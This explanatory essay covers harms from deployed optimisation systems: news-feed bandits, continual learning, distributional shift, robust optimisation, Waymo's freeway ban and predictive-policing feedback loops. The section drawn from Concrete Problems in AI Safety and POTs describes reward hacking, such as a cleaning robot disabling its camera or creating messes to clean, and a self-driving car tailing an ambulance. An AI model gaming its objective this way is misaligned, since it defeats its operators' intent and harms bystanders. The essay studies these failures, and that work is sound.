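# Distributional shift, exploration risk and reward hacking as sources of harm in deployed optimisation systems

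## Optimisation systems that learn in use, and how their failures were named

An optimisation system is software that keeps adjusting its behaviour in response to live feedback from its users, to improve a number its operator measures, such as clicks, journey times or revenue. News feeds, advertising auctions and navigation apps work this way, as do some of the language models behind chatbots. Researchers have described several ways such systems do harm while working more or less as built. Much of their vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

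### A news feed and its loop

In early 2016 Microsoft made a learning system the default for ordering stories on the homepage of MSN, its news portal, for every logged-in reader. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the system. When a reader opens the homepage, the system looks up their location and, if they are logged in, their age and the topics of their past clicks. It then chooses an article for the most prominent slot from a pool picked by editors, which typically contains tens of articles. It waits ten minutes for a click, then passes the result to the training program. Every five minutes, the web servers receive a new model trained on the latest clicks.

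In reinforcement learning terms, the reader's details are the context, showing a particular article is an action, and the reward is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 if not. The policy is the rule that selects an action for each context. A crude policy would be to show politics to adults and sport to teenagers. Training is a search for the policy with the highest average reward.

Clicks on a news site are a proxy objective, a stand-in for something harder to measure, such as whether the reader found the page worth visiting. In a two-week trial, the system raised the click rate on one segment of the MSN page by more than 25% over the editors' ordering, and on a busier segment by 5.3%. Visits per reader and average visit length held steady or rose, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that clicks were in line with longer-term goals in this case. That is some evidence, but visits and visit length are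 also proxies based on use, and none of the three shows whether readers came away better informed.

Current feeds use a richer proxy of the same kind. When the social network X published its ranking code on 20 January 2026, the announcement described a system that ranks every post by predicted engagement instead of by hand-written features, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The developer notes that X publishes with the code describe the final score as a weighted combination of predicted probabilities, which one can write as

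$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted chance that the reader will respond to the post in way $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives to that response. The weights are a statement of what the company wants, and people set them.

The system records only how readers respond to the article it shows, so if it always showed the current favourite, a good story with an unlucky start might never be shown again. The remedy is exploration, which means taking an action that does not look best now in order to learn about it. MSN used the simplest method, called epsilon-greedy. The system picks an article at random from the pool with probability $\epsilon$, which MSN set at 33%, and otherwise picks the one it rates highest. With 20 articles in the pool, the favourite appears 67% of the time by choice and another 1.65% at random, and each of the other 19 appears 1.65%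 of the time. About 31 readers in every 100 therefore get a top story that the system rates as second-best or worse.

Statisticians call this kind of task a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, gave the news feed its standard form as a bandit, using the front page of Yahoo!. At each trial $t$ the algorithm observes a user and the available articles, chooses an article $a_t$, receives a payoff $r_{t,a_t}$ and updates its selection rule. They measure success by regret, the reward lost by not having taken the best available action each time:

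$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu_t^{*} - \mu_t\right),$$

where $\mu_t^{*}$ is the expected payoff of the best article on offer at trial $t$ and $\mu_t$ is that of the article the algorithm chose.

Suppose readers click one article 5% of the time and another 3% of the time, and there are 10,000 page views. A system that never explores and has settled on the weaker article after a bad start loses 2 clicks per 100 views, so its regret is 200 clicks. An epsilon-greedy system at MSN's setting that has already identified the better article shows the weaker one in 16.5% of views, or 1,650 times, and loses 33 clicks. Exploration loses few clicks here, and better methods lose even fewer. The algorithm that Li and colleagues proposed adds an uncertainty bonus to each article's estimated click rate and picks the highest total, so that it explores articles it has little data on. In a test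 on logged Yahoo! traffic, it drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored who the reader was.

Regret, however, is measured only in clicks. If an exploratory choice harms the reader without losing a click, the formula does not count that harm.

The bandit model also leaves out time. It treats each choice as affecting only the immediate reward, with the next reader arriving just as they would have anyway. The fuller model is the Markov decision process, the central formalism of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It has four parts. The world is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, the world passes to a new state $s'$ (a transition), and a reward $r$ comes back. The probability function

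$$p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

describes how likely each new state and reward is, given the old state and the action. Study notes on the book, *Reinforcement Learning, An Introduction*, place the contextual bandit between the plain bandit and this full model: the choice depends on the context, but it does not change what comes next. A month of crime stories may turn an occasional reader of crime stories into a steady one, or may drive that reader away. In a Markov decision process that is a transition. A bandit model has no place for it, and MSN's system was a bandit, although its readers came back every day.

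### Fixed, retrained and continually learning models

The simplest deployed models do not learn in use. Engineers train them once and leave them unchanged, so their performance can decline as conditions change. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN news data and tested it, without updates, on the next two days. On the second day it earned 73% of the click rate of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day 46%. The articles and the readers' interests had both changed. News is an extreme case, and a handwriting-recognition model would stay accurate far longer.

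The usual remedy is to store what users did, retrain the model on it every night or every month, and swap in the new version. A continually learning system updates without waiting for the next batch. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built for recommendations and advertising. Its training machines read user actions from a live queue. About once a minute, they send the changed parameters for individual users and items to the machines that serve the public, and once a day they send the parts of the network that change more slowly.

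Liu and colleagues tested how much frequent updates help. Using seven days of public advertising data, they trained a model on the first five days, then either left it unchanged or kept updating it through the last two. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The unchanged model scored about 79.4%. Updating every five hours gave 79.66%, every hour 79.78%, and every half hour 79.80%, so the gains were small and levelled off quickly. In a live trial on one of ByteDance's advertising models, however, online training beat batch training by 14% to 18% on the same measure on each of seven days. The two results come from different models and different data, so the size of the benefit depends on the setting. But both favour more frequent updates, which gives companies a commercial reason to adopt continual learning, and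 the paper recommends keeping the interval between updates as short as possible.

Fixed, retrained and continually learning models fail differently. A fixed model can go stale, and it can serve some groups badly from its first day, but it does not train on data shaped by its own mistakes. Retraining introduces that risk. In a news recommender, for example, yesterday's policy chose the articles whose clicks make up today's training data. Continual learning feeds those clicks back within minutes, which leaves very little time for anyone to inspect a new version before the public uses it. Exploration is also mainly useful in systems that will learn again, since the results of a trial are of no use to a model that nobody intends to update or replace. The boundaries between these types are loose in practice. MSN's system learned continually but reset its learning rate every day so that recent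 clicks would carry enough weight.

### Accidents sorted by cause

Much of the language for these failures goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). They wrote about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful results the designer did not expect. They sorted accidents by where in the process things went wrong, and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

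If a cleaning robot is rewarded when it detects no mess in an office, it can get the full reward by switching off its camera or by covering the mess with something it cannot see through. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes in order to clean them. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the proxy objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" attributes such failures to the objective itself and notes that they can persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A robot that understood the office perfectly would be better able to find these strategies.

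Even if the designer has written a flawless objective, which gives every stain and scorched socket its correct weight, the robot still has to learn how to mop by trying things. Most of these experiments are harmless, but pushing a wet mop into an electrical outlet is dangerous, and is an example of unsafe exploration. Harm can also come from distributional shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. A robot trained on factory floors may use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap, having met no pets in training. Amodei and colleagues write the training distribution as $p_0$ and the distribution in use as $p^*$. When the two differ, they want a model to perform well often on $p^*$ and to detect when it is performing badly. Detection matters because models often give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar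 inputs, so nobody thinks to check them.

The robot with the flawless objective would have made none of these mistakes if its beliefs about sockets, chemicals and animals had been perfect. Sorting failures this way is useful because better data and more careful learning can fix unsafe exploration and distributional shift, but not a reward function that rewards the wrong thing.

The same paper covers two more problems. The first is negative side effects, which also come from a wrong objective. A robot may knock over a vase, for example, because its objective covers only mess. The second can arise even when the designer knows the right objective, if it is impractical to evaluate often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask everyone in the office about every object on the floor.

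One of their examples comes from a kind of system already in use, and it fits the classification less neatly than the robot does. An algorithm places advertisements and sets the more popular ones in larger type. Suppose readers would click two ads equally often, 2% of the time, in ordinary type, and that larger type doubles the click rate. By chance, the first ad gets 25 clicks in its first 1,000 showings and the second gets 17, so the algorithm enlarges the first. Over the next 1,000 showings, the first gets about 40 clicks and the second about 20, which seems to confirm that the first is better. The larger type then keeps the first ad ahead, and the click totals never show that the two were equally good.

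Amodei and colleagues class this feedback loop as reward hacking because clicks stop measuring an ad's usefulness once the system's display decisions drive them. It could fairly be classed as a failure of learning instead, since an engineer who recorded the type size and compared ads only at equal sizes could learn which were more useful without changing the objective. When a system generates its own training data, it can be hard to tell whether the objective or the data is at fault.

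They write that ad systems with obviously broken loops are discovered in testing or replaced when results are poor, causing a temporary loss of revenue. This describes the operator's loss but omits the harm to the advertiser whose equally good ad disappeared.

### Harms sorted by who bears them

*POTs* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) started from the people affected by optimisation systems. It defined these as systems that capture and manipulate people's behaviour and environments under the logic of optimisation. This definition is broad enough to cover the ride-hailing company Uber setting fares, the navigation app Waze proposing routes, and a bank using optimisation to decide on loans, whether or not the bank's model learns in use. The paper listed seven kinds of harm and called them externalities, the economists' word for costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part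 in the decision that caused them.

| Externality | Example |
|---|---|
| Disregard for non-users and environments | Navigation apps send heavy traffic down residential streets, past people who do not use the app |
| Disregard for certain users | The mobile game Pokémon Go favoured cities and left rural areas and black neighbourhoods short of in-game resources |
| Exploration risk passed to users and environments | Companies try out new features on their users to see what works |
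| Distributional shift | A voice recogniser trained only on men's voices fails on women's |
| Unfair distribution of errors | Facial recognition misclassifies the faces of black women |
| Unintended actions that fulfil the intended outcome (reward hacking) | A self-driving car tails an ambulance to shorten its journey |
| Mass data collection | Private information leaks out through people's interactions with the system |

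Their mathematical model makes the economic term fairly exact. It is a relative of the Markov decision process with many agents, each of whom can observe only part of the state. Users, non-users and the surroundings act, the system responds, and the world moves to a new state. The system picks its policy to maximise

$$V_o = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t B_o\right],$$

where $B_o$ is the benefit to the system at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later benefits. Every other agent $i$ has a benefit $B_i$ of its own, and no $B_i$ appears in the sum. A resident of a quiet street affects Waze's calculation only insofar as the resident's behaviour affects $B_o$. On this model an externality needs no malfunction. It is whatever happens to the $B_i$ while the algorithm raises $B_o$.

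The term "externality" fits some of the listed harms poorly. An externality classically falls on third parties, but a Pokémon Go player in the countryside and an MSN reader who gets a randomly chosen story are both customers. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025), which repeats most of the seven harms and draws on both earlier papers, instead counts people as external if the objective leaves out their goals. In its example, a company staggers its employees' visits to the water cooler to save time. The employees are part of the company, but they wanted to talk to one another, and the schedule assigned no value to talk. By that standard, users of a feed can be external to its optimisation.

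Four of the seven harms concern how a system learns: distributional shift, unfair distribution of errors, exploration risk and reward hacking. The other three have more to do with whom an operator chose to serve and how much data it collects. Distributional shift, exploration risk and reward hacking come from the 2016 list. Overdorf and colleagues cite that paper directly for reward hacking, though they dispute its assumption that such harms are accidents. The meaning of exploration risk changes slightly between the two papers. Amodei and colleagues' typical case is a robot helicopter that flies into the ground, which harms its owner as well as anyone underneath. Overdorf and colleagues emphasise that the operator gains the knowledge while users and their surroundings bear the risk.

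The 2016 classification has no category for errors that fall unevenly across groups. It mentions fairness as a separate concern, and it is not obvious where such errors would fit. If a designer asks for the highest overall accuracy and gets a system that achieves it but performs worse for a small group, the fault could lie in the objective, which counts only the total, or in the training data, which contains too few members of that group.

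Overdorf and colleagues list uneven errors separately from distributional shift. Shift arises when a system built in one setting is used in another. Uneven errors arise because an algorithm that maximises overall success favours the most likely option, and so can misclassify minorities while its accuracy stays high. The distinction is sound, since uneven errors can occur even when the training data match the population exactly. But their own examples show how often the two problems coincide, and each example could plausibly be listed under the other category. They list the voice recogniser under shift, though its failure is an uneven distribution of errors between men and women. They list the face recogniser under uneven errors, but part of their explanation is that minorities were underrepresented in training, which will often mean that the training data differed from the people the system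 was later used on.

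## Why minimising average error fails some groups more than others

Most learning systems are trained to minimise average loss, where loss measures how wrong a prediction was for one person. Because the average counts everyone equally, each group influences the model in proportion to its size, and a model can have a low average loss while making large errors for a small group. A distributional shift can expose this existing gap between groups.

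### One number for two groups

Suppose 90% of a system's users have a true value of +1 and 10% have −1. The system cannot tell them apart and has to pick one number $\theta$ for everybody. It picks the number with the lowest mean squared error, which means minimising

$$0.9\,(\theta - 1)^2 + 0.1\,(\theta + 1)^2 .$$

The value that minimises average squared loss is the population mean, 0.8. Each majority user's loss is then $(1 - 0.8)^2 = 0.04$, and each minority user's is $(-1 - 0.8)^2 = 3.24$, which is 81 times as large. The average loss across all users is 0.36.

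No other number gives a lower average loss, so more data of the same kind would not help. As the minority's share of users shrinks, the average loss falls but the minority's loss rises. When the minority is 1% of users, the system picks 0.98, the average loss drops to 0.04 and the minority's loss rises to 3.92.

The gap arises because the two groups need different answers and the model can give only one. A system that knew each user's group could return +1 for one group and −1 for the other and make no errors. Real models fall between these two cases. The audio gives a speech recogniser some information about a speaker's accent, but the recogniser may have too few examples of that accent to use the information. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call the combination of low average loss and high loss for some group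 "representation disparity". They cite published cases in face recognition, language identification and automatic video captioning.

The operator now uses the same model in a town where the two groups are equal in size. The model still returns 0.8, but the average loss is now $(0.04 + 3.24)/2 = 1.64$, more than four times what it was. Neither group's loss has changed, though an engineer who tracks only the average would call this a failure under distributional shift. The minority's loss was already 3.24, and the move only gave it more weight. If the two groups had had equal losses, changing their proportions would not have changed the average.

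The move accounts for only part of the 1.64. The best single number for the new town is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. Retraining on the new town's population would therefore remove 0.64, and the remaining 1.00 comes from giving two groups the same answer.

### Reweighting the training data

Engineers can sometimes correct for a shift without collecting new outcomes. Write $x$ for what the system knows about a person and $y$ for what it has to predict, with $p_0$ for the training distribution and $p^*$ for the distribution in use, as before. Covariate shift is the case where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not:

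$$p_0(x) \neq p^*(x), \qquad p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x).$$

Importance weighting then multiplies each training example's loss by

$$w(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)} ,$$

so that examples count according to how common they will be in use. Suppose the training records include each person's group. A majority example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a minority example gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted mean is 0, the right choice for the new town.

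Reweighting works badly when the two distributions are far apart. Suppose the minority was one person in 1,000 in training but is half the population in deployment. Each minority example now has a weight of 500. In a training set of 10,000 people, ten of them carry half the total weight, and because people within a group differ, a different ten would give a noticeably different model. A standard measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, $n / \mathbb{E}[w^2]$, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. For a training set of 10,000, it is 3,600 if the minority was 10% of the training data and 40 if it was 0.1%. If the group is missing from the training data altogether, perhaps because the system never collected data on it, calculating its weight means dividing by zero, and there are no examples to reweight.

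The covariate shift assumption can also be false. If the records leave out the group, then among people who look identical to the system, 10% have a value of −1 in training and 50% do in the new town. The relation between $x$ and $y$ has changed, and weights based on $x$ will not fix it. Checking the assumption requires outcomes from the new setting, which engineers usually lack, so a model corrected in this way can be wrong without anyone noticing.

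### When badly served users leave

In the town example the population changed for reasons unconnected with the model. Hashimoto and colleagues studied what happens when the model's own errors change it. In their set-up, users who get poor results are more likely to leave, and the operator retrains the model on those who stay. The expected number of users in group $k$ follows

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu\!\left(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\right) + b_k .$$

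Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the group's size in round $t$, $R_k$ is its average loss under the current model $\theta^{(t)}$, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The function $\nu$ gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as loss rises. Each group's share of users becomes its share of the next training set. This is a self-induced shift, meaning that deploying the system causes it.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 users, with 1,000 newcomers to each group per round. The model used a straight line to separate two classes of points, and users left in proportion to its error rate on their group. The model started close to a line that was accurate for both groups, but the best line for either group alone classified only half of the other group correctly. When chance errors drove a few users out of one group, the next model fitted the other group slightly better,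 so more users left the first group and the imbalance grew. On most runs, accuracy for the shrinking group fell sharply after about 300 rounds. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from that group.

"Almost none" refers to the group's share, since 1,000 new members still arrived in every round. Under this rule, a group with a constant error rate $R$ settles at $b/R$ users, where $b$ is the number who join each round. That is 2,000 people at a 50% error rate and 100,000 at 1%. The first group would make up about 2% of the training data even though both groups kept signing up in equal numbers.

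A version of the earlier example shows how a fair starting point can be unstable. Two equal groups have values +1 and −1. The best single number is 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. If the fraction who stay at loss $x$ is $\nu(x) = e^{-x}$, about 37% of each group remain after each round, and newcomers replace the rest. In principle, this balance could last forever.

If the +1 group grows by chance to 51% of users, the system picks 0.02, and the losses become about 0.96 for the larger group and 1.04 for the smaller. About 38.3% of the larger group then stay, compared with 35.3% of the smaller. Once the newcomers have joined, the larger group makes up 51.1% of users. While the imbalance is small, it grows by about a tenth each round, so it doubles roughly every seven rounds.

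The paper's general condition covers any number $k$ of equally large groups with equal losses. For a strongly convex loss (one curved like a bowl, as squared error is), the balance is unstable if

$$\rho_{\max}\!\left(\nabla L\, H^{-1} \nabla L^{\top}\right) > \frac{1 - \nu(R)}{-\nu'(R)/k} .$$

The left side measures how strongly a change in the mix of users affects the groups' losses. $\nabla L$ holds the slope of each group's loss at the current model, $H$ is the Hessian, or second derivative, of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The right side depends on how users react to loss. In the example the slopes are 2 and −2 and the Hessian is 2, so the left side is $(2^2 + 2^2)/2 = 4$. The right side is $2(e - 1)$, or about 3.4, so the balance is unstable. The paper prints the inverse of the Hessian, 1/2, as the Hessian, but its figure of 4 for the left side is correct.

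The margin between 4 and 3.4 is not large, and it depends on how users are assumed to behave. If they left faster, with $\nu(x) = e^{-1.5x}$, the threshold would rise to about 4.6 and the balance would hold. Newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, would then make up nearly four-fifths of each training set, so small imbalances would fade. If the model minimised absolute instead of squared error, the best single number would jump to +1 as soon as the group at +1 was slightly larger, and Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention function can stabilise the balance.

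Requiring the model to treat groups alike may not prevent this. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) examined several common fairness rules, including equal rates of positive decisions and equal false positive rates. They proved that if a group is treated better as its share of users grows, while the other group is treated worse, then a group whose share starts to fall will keep losing share. This condition can hold even when the model follows those rules, because the rules may equalise the wrong thing. For instance, if loan applicants stay with a lender because it approves them, equal error rates would not keep them. Zhang and colleagues show that a suitable rule exists if the operator knows what makes people leave, but they acknowledge that this is difficult to know in practice.

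Both papers assume that badly served users leave, but neither includes observations of this happening. Zhang and colleagues' motivating example is voice assistants such as Alexa and Google Home, which work better for native speakers, and they suppose that this might drive non-native speakers away. That is possible, but someone with no better alternative may keep using a poor recogniser. Their speech would then stay in the training data, which would stop the spiral, but they would still face the errors. A company would need departure records broken down by quality of service to tell which was happening. A falling share of the data would not be enough, since a group can also shrink because fewer of its members sign up.

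### Training for the worst case

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the worst of a range of possible populations instead of on the observed one. It minimises

$$R_{\text{dro}}(\theta; r) = \sup_{Q \,:\, D_{\chi^2}(Q \| P) \le r} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta; Z)\right] .$$

$P$ is the observed distribution of users, $\ell(\theta; Z)$ is the loss on a user $Z$, and $Q$ ranges over reweighted versions of $P$. The chi-squared divergence $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$, and $r$ is the largest divergence allowed. For any model, the worst-case $Q$ puts extra weight on the users the model serves badly.

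The method does not require data on who belongs to which group. The operator specifies only the size of the smallest group to protect, as a fraction $\alpha_{\min}$ of users. Setting the limit to $r = (1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$ lets $Q$ consist entirely of any group at least that large, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss of any such group. The method is therefore useful for services that do not collect demographic data, and for protecting groups that nobody thought to define.

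In the opening example, with $\alpha_{\min}$ set to 10%, $Q$ can consist of the minority alone or the majority alone. The method therefore picks 0, where the two losses are equal. The minority's loss falls from 3.24 to 1, the majority's rises from 0.04 to 1, and the average rises from 0.36 to 1.

In practice, training works through a threshold $\eta$. The model minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\left(\ell(\theta; Z) - \eta\right)_+^2\right],$$

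where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. With a threshold of 0.5 and a model returning 0.8, a majority user's loss of 0.04 contributes nothing and a minority user contributes $(3.24 - 0.5)^2$, about 7.5. Training then moves the number towards the minority until the majority's loss also crosses the threshold. This is a small change to ordinary training code and works with neural networks.

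In the simulation with two groups of 1,000, robust training kept accuracy stable at about 80%. When Hashimoto and colleagues varied the group sizes, a minority as small as 1% still got about 75% accuracy. They also proved that if the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round, no group's share falls below $\alpha_{\min}$, although they say this condition is hard to verify in practice.

They then tested the method with people using an autocomplete tool. They took 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English, and trained simple next-word models on five mixtures of them, with African-American English making up between 10% and 90% of the tweets. They trained on each mixture once for average loss and once robustly, giving ten systems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid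 tasks, retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing, giving 1,000 responses in total.

Hashimoto and colleagues fed the answers into their departure model. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the retention rate from 0.7 to 0.85, but it left the majority dialect slightly worse off. Small differences in retention compound, so if the same number of newcomers arrives each round, a group that keeps 70% of its members per round settles at 3.3 times that number, and one that keeps 85% settles at 6.7 times.

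The satisfaction scores are direct evidence that the choice of training objective affects how well a tool serves people writing in a minority dialect. The retention figures are weaker evidence because they come from a yes-or-no survey question put to paid workers whom the researchers had assigned to a dialect, and nobody tracked whether anyone stopped using the tool. Surprisingly, under robust training, workers assigned to the minority dialect were more satisfied than those assigned to the majority one. Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss did not capture.

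The cost to everyone else can be much higher than it was in the autocomplete test. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, generated artificial data with an 80% majority and a 20% minority that no single straight line could serve well. They retrained each model for 30 rounds while the simulated people adjusted their features in response to it. With the weakest adjustment they report, the results were:

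| Training method | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.3% | 54.0% | 83.4% |
| Distributionally robust | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.4% |

In a population of 80 majority and 20 minority members, robust training would correctly classify about 2.6 more minority members and 16.5 fewer majority members, or roughly six new errors for each one removed. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does, and someone who thinks all errors are equally bad would reject it. Hashimoto and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls to defend giving priority to the worst-off group, and they accept that the objections to Rawls also apply to their method, including the charge of extreme aversion to risk. The ratio of new errors to removed ones is so high here partly because the model can draw only one line. A more flexible model, or one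 that could identify the groups, might improve the minority's results with far fewer added errors for the majority.

Sensitivity to outliers is a harder problem, because the method cannot distinguish a neglected group from bad data. Suppose 89% of users have a value of +1, 10% have −1, and typing errors have given the remaining 1% a recorded value of −9. Average-loss training picks 0.70, close to the 0.8 it would pick without the errors. Robust training set to protect groups as small as 1% picks −4, halfway between the two extremes. The genuine minority's loss is then 9 and the majority's is 25, whereas picking 0 would have given both groups a loss of 1. An attacker could produce the same effect by submitting false data. Setting $\alpha_{\min}$ higher limits the damage but leaves smaller groups unprotected. Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using the method for high-stakes decisions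 such as loans and admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the groups known to suffer discrimination.

### A good average and a closed freeway

Averages can hide rare conditions just as they hide small groups. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, tests each version of its driving software before release. Its cars therefore don't learn from minute to minute as a news feed does, but an average of their results can still hide rare conditions. In September 2026 Waymo reported that, over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June, its cars had been involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a separate research body, found a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs'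 *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered work zones where people were present. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo said the recent construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

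The ban and the 82% are compatible. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on ordinary streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the Institute's study contained no highway driving either. A measure based on injuries also does not count a car that enters a work zone and happens to hit nobody.

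Even a dangerous condition that did cause injuries could barely change the overall crash rate. According to Waymo's figures up to March 2026, its cars were involved in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.91 for human drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of Waymo's miles ran past construction closures and that the crash rate there was ten times as high. Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.71 to about 0.72, and the reduction relative to human drivers would still round to 82%. The people at risk would be road workers, who are few and are not Waymo's customers.

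Breaking the average down helps, but the results need careful reading. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes were only 48% below it. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmark was three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates were fairly close, at 0.70 and 0.91 per million miles. In the Institute's study, which also counted crashes without injuries, the order was reversed, with 71% fewer crashes in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. That study used data from 2021 to 2024 and a different definition of a crash, so the results do not contradict each other, but a ranking of cities based on either one alone would be unreliable.

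The freeway incidents may be a case of distributional shift, since closures are rare and their layout changes from night to night, but this is not established. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after its software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so the company knew about the problem and had tried to correct it before November. A car might enter a closure because its training data contained too few of them, or because its software recognised the closure but gave more weight to some other hazard, and an outside observer could not tell which. Whatever the cause, and however well the cars perform on average, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the department considers lifting the ban.

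## When a system sees only the results of its own decisions

In the simulations by Hashimoto and colleagues, a group gradually disappeared from the training data because its members left. A system's own decisions can also leave gaps in its data. A police force discovers offences mainly where it sends officers, and a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. Under selective feedback, a system learns only from the outcomes of actions it chose. A mistaken estimate can then last indefinitely, because the system never collects the evidence that would correct it.

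### Patrols drawn from an urn

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for area A and black balls for area B, and the mix of colours is the current estimate of how crime divides between them. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. It adds another ball of the same colour only if the officer finds an incident, which happens with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.

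If the urn starts with 10 balls of each colour and both areas have a crime rate of 10%, there is a 5% chance that the officer goes to A on the first day and finds a crime. A's share of the balls then rises from 50% to 52.4%, which makes A slightly more likely to get the next patrol, although the officer has learned nothing about B that day.

Ensign and colleagues' target is for each area to receive patrols in proportion to its share of crime, which here means half each. The urn does not reliably get there. When the crime rates are equal, A's long-run share $x$ is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose density is

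$$f(x) \propto x^{\,n_A - 1}(1-x)^{\,n_B - 1},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of balls at the start. The crime rate does not appear in the formula. With one ball of each colour, every long-run share is equally likely, so in half of all runs one area ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

Starting with more balls in the urn makes the outcome less random but no more accurate. For their simulations, Ensign and colleagues used historical incident counts from Oakland, California, which gave 609 balls to one district and 379 to another. If the two districts had equal crime rates, the first would still settle at 62% of patrols, give or take a point or two, because that was its share of the historical incidents.

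Unequal rates produce a more extreme result. Let A's rate be 10% and B's 11%, so that A's correct share is 10/21, or 47.6%. When a new ball goes in, the chance that it is one of A's is

$$\frac{n_A \lambda_A}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B},$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are now the current numbers of balls. If the urn happens to hold exactly the correct mix, this chance is 45.2%, which is already too low. B gains twice over, since it has more balls and each visit to it is more productive. At any mix, A's chance of getting the next ball is below its current share, and in the long run B receives every patrol.

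However, starting from 100 balls of each colour, A's share would typically take about 130,000 patrols to fall from 50% to 40%, which is more than 350 years at one patrol a day. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records, as PredPol, the best-known commercial system, did. Ensign and colleagues simulated discarding by removing each ball with a probability of 1% per round. They ran the urn for 1,000 days, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for the two Oakland districts. Patrols converged on the busier district, although its correct share of patrols was 56.7%.

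### When residents also report crime

Police records also contain incidents that residents report, and these arrive from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Let discovered incidents carry a weight $w_d$ in the data and reported incidents a weight $w_r = 1 - w_d$. Ensign and colleagues assume that both kinds occur in proportion to true crime. Write $\lambda^*$ for A's correct share and

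$$\kappa = \frac{w_r(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)}{w_d(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)}$$

for the total weight of reports relative to the weighted gap in discoveries. A's long-run share is then

$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \lambda^*\kappa}\,.$$

With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, $\kappa$ is 21 and the formula gives $11 - \sqrt{111}$, or 46.4%. Other weights give:

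| Weight on discovered incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

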